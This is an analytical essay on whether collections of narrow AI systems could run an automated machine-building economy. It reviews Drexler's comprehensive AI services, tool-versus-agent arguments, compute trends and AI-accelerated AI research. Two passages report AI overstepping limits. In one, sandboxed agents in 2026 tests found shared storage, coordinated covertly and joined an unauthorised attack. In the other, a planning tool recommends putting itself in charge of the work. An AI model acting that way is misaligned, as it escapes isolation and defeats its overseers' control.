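A single narrow system couldn't run a chain that includes mining, chipmaking and the design of new machines, but a large collection of narrow systems might. Whether the collection could do so without people depends mostly on whether it could invent new kinds of machine and deal with unforeseen failures.

### What each job requires

Copying a known design needs no intelligence if the instructions are complete. Bacteria do it through chemistry alone, and von Neumann's constructor only follows the instructions on its tape. A bacterium's instructions evolved through billions of years of natural selection, but nobody has a full set for an industry. Much of what steelworkers and chip technicians know isn't in any manual. Writing it all down would be a very broad job, although nobody would have to repeat it for every copy.

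Most factory tasks, such as scheduling deliveries, guiding a cutting tool or checking a weld, are bounded and have measurable results. Fanuc's robots have reportedly built other robots for up to 30 days at a time with nobody present, using ordinary industrial controls. A whole economy would need many such systems. O*NET, a US government database of occupations, lists roughly 19,000 tasks, and though each may be narrow, somebody has to automate all the ones that matter.

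Narrow AI can also improve a known tool if somebody has decided what can change and how to score the result. A program that designs gearboxes can simulate thousands of tooth shapes, but it won't find a motor that needs no gearbox unless its search includes motors.

Invention is harder because nobody has set the limits of the search. The inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope had to combine quantum physics with very fine mechanical control and a way to keep out vibration. They also had to decide what the instrument was for and how to tell whether it worked. Evolution produced eyes, wings and ribosomes without intelligence, so trial and error can replace understanding, but it took an enormous number of trials. A computer can run trials much faster, but only for things it can simulate accurately.

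People have often overestimated how general an AI must be to solve a hard problem. The AI researcher Richard Ngo notes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that several "grand challenges" in AI, including chess, were solved by systems far less general than people had expected. AlphaFold 2 is a similar case in protein folding. These successes are good evidence that narrow AI can solve hard problems, but people had already set the goals, so they are much weaker evidence that it can decide which machine to invent.

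Repair may need a less general AI than it seems to, because a growing industry can replace machines it can't fix. Suppose it has 10,000 machines, each fails once a year, and narrow repair systems can fix 99 per cent of the failures. Scrapping the 100 machines a year with unfamiliar faults would lengthen a one-year doubling time by only about five days.

Replacing machines doesn't help when they all have the same fault. If a change in a lubricant's chemistry makes bearings seize, the new machines will seize too. Somebody has to connect the failures with the lubricant, find out what changed and choose a substitute. This may require chemistry, mechanics and purchasing records, and a repair system trained on past faults might not find the cause.

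### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler makes the most detailed case that bounded systems could do all this together. In his model, comprehensive AI services, advanced AI is a collection of services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a person or another program. High-level services work by using narrower ones.

One of his examples is engineering design, which he divides into several jobs:

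1. One system talks with the client and works out what the client wants.
2. Another turns the request into a technical specification.
3. Design systems propose candidates, simulate them, score them and try again.
4. A shared library stores useful designs for later projects.
5. Further systems help people check and compare the finished designs, and experience with the products improves later ones.

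In practice, he expects the parts to be more specialised than this, because designing a circuit takes different methods from designing an aircraft structure.

Drexler treats AI research in the same way. This research includes inventing training methods, creating tests, searching for better network structures and designing chips, and none of these tasks requires competence in everything. He argues that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these, since people do them now.

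This would produce recursive improvement without a machine that rewrites itself. Suppose one system discovers a better training method. Developers use the method to train a better chip-design system, and the new chips let the first system, or its replacement, test more methods. Each system can stay fixed until its developers replace it, while the technology base, meaning the shared stock of methods, components and hardware, improves.

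Drexler points out that AI can separate learning from doing, which people can't easily do. The maker of a self-driving car can collect data from the whole fleet, train a new version in one place, test it and send it to every car, so the cars don't have to learn while they drive. A repair system for factories could improve in the same way, using records of faults from thousands of sites.

He argues that such a collection would amount to general intelligence, which he defines as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. If a request falls in a gap between tiles, a development service trains a new system to fill it. If that fails, a broader and slower research service looks for a new method. The collection could therefore take on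 any task, although no single application system could.

The collection also needs a way to find the right service for a request. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as long lists of numbers, so that similar tasks have similar lists. Software available when he wrote could find the 100 closest matches among more than ten million lists within milliseconds.

His main evidence that specialists can cover a wide field comes from human organisations. A chemical company needs chemists, engineers, accountants and salespeople, but it doesn't need one person who can do all four jobs. In AI systems, a division of labour has sometimes emerged without being programmed. In a translation system from 2017, a managing network sent fragments of each sentence to a few of the system's thousands of small "expert" networks. During training, the experts came to specialise in different features of language.

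Drexler makes a good case that general results don't require a single self-modifying agent, but he doesn't show that every part could be narrow. His argument about AI research assumes that AI can automate any human task, but whether it can automate invention and unforeseen repairs is the point in dispute. His services can also be very broad. They include scientific inquiry and long-term planning, and the systems that develop new services cover large regions of his task space.

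### Who puts the pieces together?

Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, objects that many individual tasks need general intelligence. His example is planning a defence against nuclear attack, which offers few past cases to learn from. People handle such problems with common sense, which they probably acquire by knowing a little about thousands of subjects. As Alexander reports, Drexler agrees that some services will need broad knowledge, reasoning across many fields and the ability to learn as they go, but maintains that these are still services. This is a reasonable argument that AI need not be an independent agent with its own long-term goals, but in making it he concedes that some services cannot stay narrow.

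The parts of a machine also affect one another. A lighter robot arm may vibrate more, which changes the control software, and may allow a smaller motor, which changes the cooling. With 100 specialist systems, 4,950 pairs might need to exchange information. Engineers already know which pairs matter in a familiar product and have agreed on standard connections. Nobody knows this yet for a new kind of machine, so the coordinator has to understand enough of each field to notice a conflict.

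Drexler replies that managing a project takes different knowledge from doing its parts. The manager of a chemical plant needn't know everything the chemists know. This is true of most plants, but an inventor can't always divide a problem into such separate parts. The coordinator could be less skilled than each specialist in that specialist's field and still need much broader knowledge than any of them.

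*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to show how much specialists can gain by working together. In one case, coders and writers who lack each other's skills join the same firms, and the coders' pay rises to nearly three times what they earned alone, though they are no better at coding. The workers are imaginary, and the result depends on how easily they can coordinate.

Real AI agents have difficulty coordinating. According to *Organizing Intelligence*, OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems said that training such groups easily produces agents that work separately instead of dividing the labour. Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and exchanged about 70,000 messages through it. About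 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorised attack. Drexler warned in 2019 that linked services might together behave like an agent that nobody intended to build.

### Would tools lose to agents?

A tool AI only gives answers or advice, while an agent AI acts on its own. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that agents will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than tools because they can take actions and learn how to learn. If so, companies that insist on tools will fall behind. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them.

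*Tools want to become agents* gives a reason that even a planning tool might recommend more independence for itself. When somebody asks for the best plan using the available resources, those resources include the AI, so a plan that puts it in charge of the work could score higher than one in which it only answers questions. The person can reject that plan, but a competitor might accept a similar one.

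Drexler accepts that speed will favour AI control in some jobs, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. He expects people to keep making strategic decisions, because these are less urgent and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer people excellent options. Factories would need both AI control and human decisions, since nobody can approve every movement of a robot arm, but a board of directors has time to decide whether to build another steelworks. Drexler also argues that a system optimised for a bounded task will spend as little effort as possible on anything else.

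Gwern's argument about automation is persuasive, but it doesn't settle how broad the AI must be, because agency and generality are different properties. A thermostat acts without human approval and is extremely narrow, while a program that only answers questions may cover almost every subject. A factory full of narrow agents could run without human approval at each step. Breadth becomes necessary when the agents run unsupervised for so long that they encounter situations outside their training.

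Drexler and Alexander also disagree less than it first appears. Drexler counts agents with limited tasks among the services, and he thinks somebody will eventually build a general, self-modifying agent unless others prevent it. He claims only that the economy wouldn't need one. Alexander doesn't see why the pressure to build one would be weak if it were more effective.

### One broad model behind many services

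Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-2. Developers then usually trained a separate system for each task, and he thought it would be surprising if one network design proved best for recognising faces, playing Go and translating French. Since then, companies have increasingly started from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks because it was trained on a very wide range of data.

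The reason is largely economic. Suppose developing a separate system for each of O*NET's 19,000 tasks would cost $10 million per task, or $190 billion in total. If a foundation model costs $10 billion and adapting it costs $1 million per task, the total is $29 billion. With these invented figures, the shared model becomes cheaper once it serves more than about 1,100 tasks. It also helps with tasks too rare to be worth a $10 million system, and an automated industry would have many of those.

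Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its general picture still fitted AI development well, but acknowledged that he had not anticipated anything like language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but now a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can give a broad model a focused job through extra training or just instructions.

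He also revised two of his arguments. In 2019 he had argued that packing many abilities into one system would be needlessly complicated. By 2023 he thought language models had weakened this objection considerably, though not decisively. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. But he still knew of no convincing argument that a single powerful agent would be more useful or safer than a well-organised group of task-focused ones.

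His reassessment mostly defends his view of how AI would be organised, which was at least partly right. But the change matters more for the machine-building chain than he allows. If the services that design, plan and diagnose are all adapted from a broad model, the chain isn't running on narrow AI, even if each one does a limited job.

A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post about this change, goes further, arguing that AI is moving towards one huge unified system instead of millions of separate ones. That depends on whether one counts models or running copies. A few companies train the leading models, but each model can run as very many copies with different instructions, tools and records. The copies can do separate jobs, like Drexler's services, although a flaw in the original model may affect all of them.

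Narrow systems will probably keep many jobs because they cost less to run. Checking millions of identical bolts with a camera, for example, doesn't require general knowledge. A well-run factory might use small, specialised programs for frequent tasks and a general model when something unusual happens.

### Are the systems of 2025 and 2026 narrow?

Some of the most useful AI tools are narrow. BindCraft designs proteins that bind to a chosen molecule, but it can't plan a laboratory's budget or repair a pump. Programs that arrange the parts of a chip or predict the forces between atoms are also narrow. A molecular factory would need many such tools.

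The systems that now write software, solve mathematical problems and help plan research are mostly general-purpose models. GPT-5, which chose the mixtures in the Ginkgo experiment on making protein, can also write a program or explain a contract. AlphaEvolve, which found the simpler arithmetic circuit, uses general language models to suggest changes and an automatic test to score them. Robotics is moving in the same direction. Gemini Robotics, which Google announced in 2025, adds control of a robot's movements to a general-purpose model.

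Mathematics is a useful comparison. In 2024 two specialised Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit, working in ordinary language. Google had given its model extra training in mathematics, so it was a broad system with a specialised skill.

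The specialised systems were nearly as good at the mathematics, but somebody had to turn ordinary questions into a form they could use. An industry made up of narrow systems would need many such translations, for example from a customer's request to a specification, or from a strange noise to a diagnosis. General models are valuable for this work even when a specialised system does the central calculation better.

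These models are beyond narrow AI if the threshold is broad competence. They outperform most people at some difficult tasks, but they haven't clearly reached human-level competence across cognitive work, which includes long projects with unclear goals, and they are further still from superintelligence. A general model is still general when it is used for only one job.

The success of these models shows that developers have found breadth useful and affordable, but not that it was necessary. Narrow systems might have done the same work with more time and money. Some people predicted that playing chess at the highest level would require general intelligence, and then a narrow program beat the world champion. But nobody has shown that narrow systems can carry out open-ended invention without people to set the goals and connect the results.

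### The parts and the whole

If 10,000 narrow systems together do everything a car company does, including planning new models and training systems for new tasks, the collection is broadly competent even if each member can do only one thing. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls this possibility "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The systems would need to find one another and exchange work, so shared communication standards could matter as much as better individual skills. If using the systems remained expensive, the network would stay sparse and general ability would arrive later.

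*Position* (2026) makes the stronger claim that systems of cooperating agents are a foreseeable path to AGI and that enlarging a single model isn't enough. It bases this partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem is weak support because it applies to a group of agents as much as to a single model, and because real problems are a small and unusual sample of all possible ones. The practical advantages of dividing work among specialists are a better argument.

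The breadth the collection needs depends on which version of the chain it has to run. Binder's steady doubling uses fixed production methods, so it mainly requires copying, operation and repair. Narrow systems could plausibly do nearly all of this once people had written down the methods. The main uncertainty is whether they could handle the worst failures. A runaway also requires costs to keep falling. Narrow systems could provide some of the savings by improving known tools, but these would shrink as each tool approached its limits.

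To reach molecular factories, the collection of narrow AIs would have to invent machines that nobody has yet designed in working detail and develop new skills for building them. A collection that could keep doing this without people would be general in Drexler's sense, even if every part were narrow. If people still chose the problems and joined the pieces together, the AI could remain narrow, but the chain would be only partly automatic, and its speed would depend on how quickly those people worked.

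## Would faster machine-building lead to general AI?

Building more machines doesn't make their controllers more capable. If a factory builds a thousand more copies of a robot that welds car doors, it can weld many more doors, but none of the robots can plan a delivery route. So if narrow systems ran the machine-building chain, general AI would not appear just because the chain kept going. Somebody would have to use the chain's output to develop general AI.

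An automated industry could supply that work with data, cheap searches through huge numbers of designs, and chips and electricity for training AI. Robots would record what happens when machines push, lift and cut things, which is the kind of data that developers lack. A million robots would together record about 117,000 hours in seven minutes, which is as long as a person has been awake by the age of 20. But the data would broaden an AI's abilities only if the robots did varied work, because a million robots making the same weld record nearly the same thing every time.

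Searching for a general AI design raises a different problem, how to score the candidates. Chess programs can be scored by having them play each other, but a system can pass any fixed list of tests for general ability by specialising in those tests. More computing power makes it easier to test each candidate, but somebody still has to decide what counts as success.

Chips are the best-supported route to general AI, because developers already know how to turn computing power into broader ability. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares GPT-2, which wrote grammatical but essentially meaningless text, with GPT-4, which could answer questions about science, law and history. GPT-4's training used 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). The method depends on broad training data,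 so a chess program trained with a million times as much computation would still only play chess.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three loops through which AI could improve AI:

- In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use a trained model.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and ASML, so that the same factories can produce better chips.
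- In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build more chip factories and run them.

The software loop needs no new machines, so only the two chip loops involve building machines. The table gives the authors' estimates, which they call very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
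| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵ times on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in the order of the table. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice, and experiments must be done physically. Chip production also needs good robots, because there are physical jobs along the whole supply chain.

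A loop accelerates if doubling what goes into it more than doubles what comes out. For software, one estimate is that each doubling of research effort gives 1.2 doublings of output, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop could either accelerate or fade. Doubling hardware research has historically given about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though laboratories and equipment contributed to that as well as thinking. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots makes the output more than double. Delays would limit a runaway in industry, and so would costs that can't fall. Both get little attention in this argument, so 80 per cent may be too high.

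The limits come from a separate note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while a person grows up and learns. If the first AI as capable as top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, software could become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching the brain. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might multiply that gain by between 10⁴ and 10¹². The combined gain has a midpoint of 10¹³, ten times the figure in the table. The estimate depends on operations in a brain and on a chip being equally useful, which nobody has established.

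The chip limits are firmer. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, and thermodynamics should allow conventional computing to reach about 3 × 10¹⁹, although present chip designs may improve only 200-fold. The limit on production comes from energy. AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, a share that could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the supply about 3,000 times. (That factor seems to refer to electricity, since total energy use could grow only about 560 times.)

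In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly as much improvement as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the number of chips doubled every year and nothing else improved, each such step would take ten years. Expanding chip production to its limit on Earth would provide fewer than two such steps.

### How much would extra chips add?

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. Together these increase effective compute 15-fold a year, or by nearly four doublings. If an automated industry supplied one extra doubling of chips every year, and developers used them all for training, effective compute would grow 30-fold a year, or by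 nearly five doublings. Measured in doublings, progress would be about 26 per cent faster.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, gives some idea of what this would mean in practice. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch AI's data that the score rises by 6.5 points when computation increases by a factor of e, or 2.72. A doubling is then worth 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the extra chips would raise that to between 18 and 19. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. (The rule is approximate. It predicts nearly 18 points a year from the present growth in effective compute, rather than the observed 14.)

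The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a historical range of twofold to sixfold a year, and one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is as high as tenfold. The extra chips would speed up progress by 30 per cent if the rate is twofold, and by 18 per cent if it is tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, but it measures the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing level of ability, rather than how quickly the best systems improve.

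Machine-building would matter more once AI companies had used up easier ways to grow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is increasing only 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computation in the largest training runs. Developers have made up some of the difference by training for longer, but Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months not to be worthwhile, and developers could reach that length around 2027. They can also use a larger share of the world's chips, but only until they are using all of them.

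Sales have grown partly because companies spend more. A dollar buys about 49 per cent more computing power each year, so spending accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7 (2.5/1.49). Spending can't grow that fast forever in an economy that grows by a few per cent a year. This table shows how much an extra doubling of chips would add as the easier sources of growth ran out, assuming algorithms still become three times as efficient every year.

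| What sets the growth of training computation | Yearly growth in effective compute | With one extra doubling of chips | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2020 (5×) | 15× | 30× | 26% |
| Chip sales (2.5×) | 7.5× | 15× | 34% |
| Better chips for the same spending (1.49×) | 4.5× | 9× | 46% |

Calling the doubling "extra" in the first two rows overstates its effect, because an automated industry that doubled every year would mostly replace the growth in spending rather than add to it. The quantity of chips would double each year instead of growing 1.7-fold, and their total computing power would grow about threefold instead of 2.5-fold. So the main benefit of automated factories would be to keep computing power growing after it would otherwise have slowed.

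That might not matter for some years. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000 times before reaching limits on power and other resources. At five times a year, that would take almost six years. The safety report also describes continued exponential growth as technically feasible until around 2030.

The example could underestimate the effect of chips, because researchers also use them to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of computing power. Under that model, one extra doubling a year would speed up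 progress by about 43 per cent instead of 26. But computing power and task length have both grown steadily, so we can't tell from the data alone how much of the growth in task length was caused by computing power.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If the software loop were strong enough, AI could become general long before robots built many chips. AI companies published several measures of this loop in 2026, all self-reported. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic as saying that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before its coding agent appeared, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company also compared Claude's choices during AI research with people's. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April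 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the 2025 models.

OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Both figures measure how much AI is used, not how much better the next model will be.

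Outside evidence is more modest. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a study of the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The study found that the share of working days on which contributors added code that would take very high effort rose from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent in a year.

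METR also tested six AI models on a public challenge to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each AI model started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000, but AI agents have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. This fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit.

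Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain an acceleration with no growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition is

r × u × c > 1

where r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index, and c is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency increases by a factor of e. They estimate that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, so r is 1, and they take c to be 6.5. An acceleration therefore requires u to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

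Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported. AI gave little or no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The score has risen by 16 points since then, so the gain per point is the sixteenth root of four, or about 9 per cent. An acceleration would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same period. They think even fourfold is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

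This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper cites, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, which the return from the reported fourfold gain would exceed. If the true gain is only twofold, the return is about 4 per cent, below either threshold. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

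Fast progress wouldn't by itself show that AI improvements are compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strong the feedback is with how quickly further research gets harder. In its model, improvements can start to compound before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without compounding, for instance because companies keep buying more chips.

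### Would the improvement be broad?

The software loop could also speed up without producing general AI. It only requires AI to get better at improving AI, and much of that work is easy to score, such as making a training program run faster. Running a mine or managing a long project is harder to score and may depend on data that developers don't have. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

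A narrow acceleration might also be short. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, optimisation can at most double its speed on that chip. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that even if AI took over all the research, progress could be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up a problem and combine their results.

But a narrow system might discover something that leads to broad ability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while in use. An AI searching only for a better test score could find such an algorithm, and developers could then apply it to jobs for which little data exists. This would be a path from narrow to general AI that doesn't need automated factories.

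### Which would come first?

Davidson and Hadshar expect general AI to come before the industrial explosion and cause it, and so does Binder. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because those jobs include real-time control and spatial reasoning. Remote-controlled hands like the ones that inspired Feynman show that machines can do skilled physical work if something competent controls them.

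This is a good reason to expect capable robots soon after general AI, but it doesn't show that an industrial explosion needs general AI. Binder's order is a forecast of which abilities will arrive first, and he points out that the growth of an automated economy doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. The economy does need AI for industrial work, including the inventions and unfamiliar repairs that may require broad competence.

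People who expect AI to become general through scaling can imagine a larger role for industry. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, better software and chip designs aren't enough to speed up progress. AI keeps improving at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 while robots build more chip factories, and it becomes far more capable than people only after a long industrial expansion. AI must first be able to do all the research and physical work of chipmaking, so machine-building in this scenario starts with very capable AI, rather than a collection of simple tools, and leads to superintelligence.

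A weaker version of the same process is already under way, because AI companies use their revenue and investors' money to buy more chips. Leaving aside the value of extra data, this loop would accelerate by itself only if each point on the capabilities index raised output by about 15 per cent. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Even if better AI caused all of that growth, revenue rose by only about 8 per cent per point. The effect on the whole economy is tiny so far. In a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8 per cent over three years, which is about 0.02 per cent per point at the present rate of progress.

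Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, denies that scaling up language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn from watching and handling the world, and that AI must be able to predict the results of its actions. Language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming doesn't refute him, because answers in those fields are unusually easy to check and because developers have improved the models with extra training as well as more computation.

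If LeCun is right, a hundred times as many chips could produce much better language models that still couldn't run a factory. But he objects to only one method, and an automated industry could also supply the physical experience he thinks is missing. Its robots might then contribute more to general AI through the data they collected than through the chips they built, if researchers found a way for AI to learn from that data.
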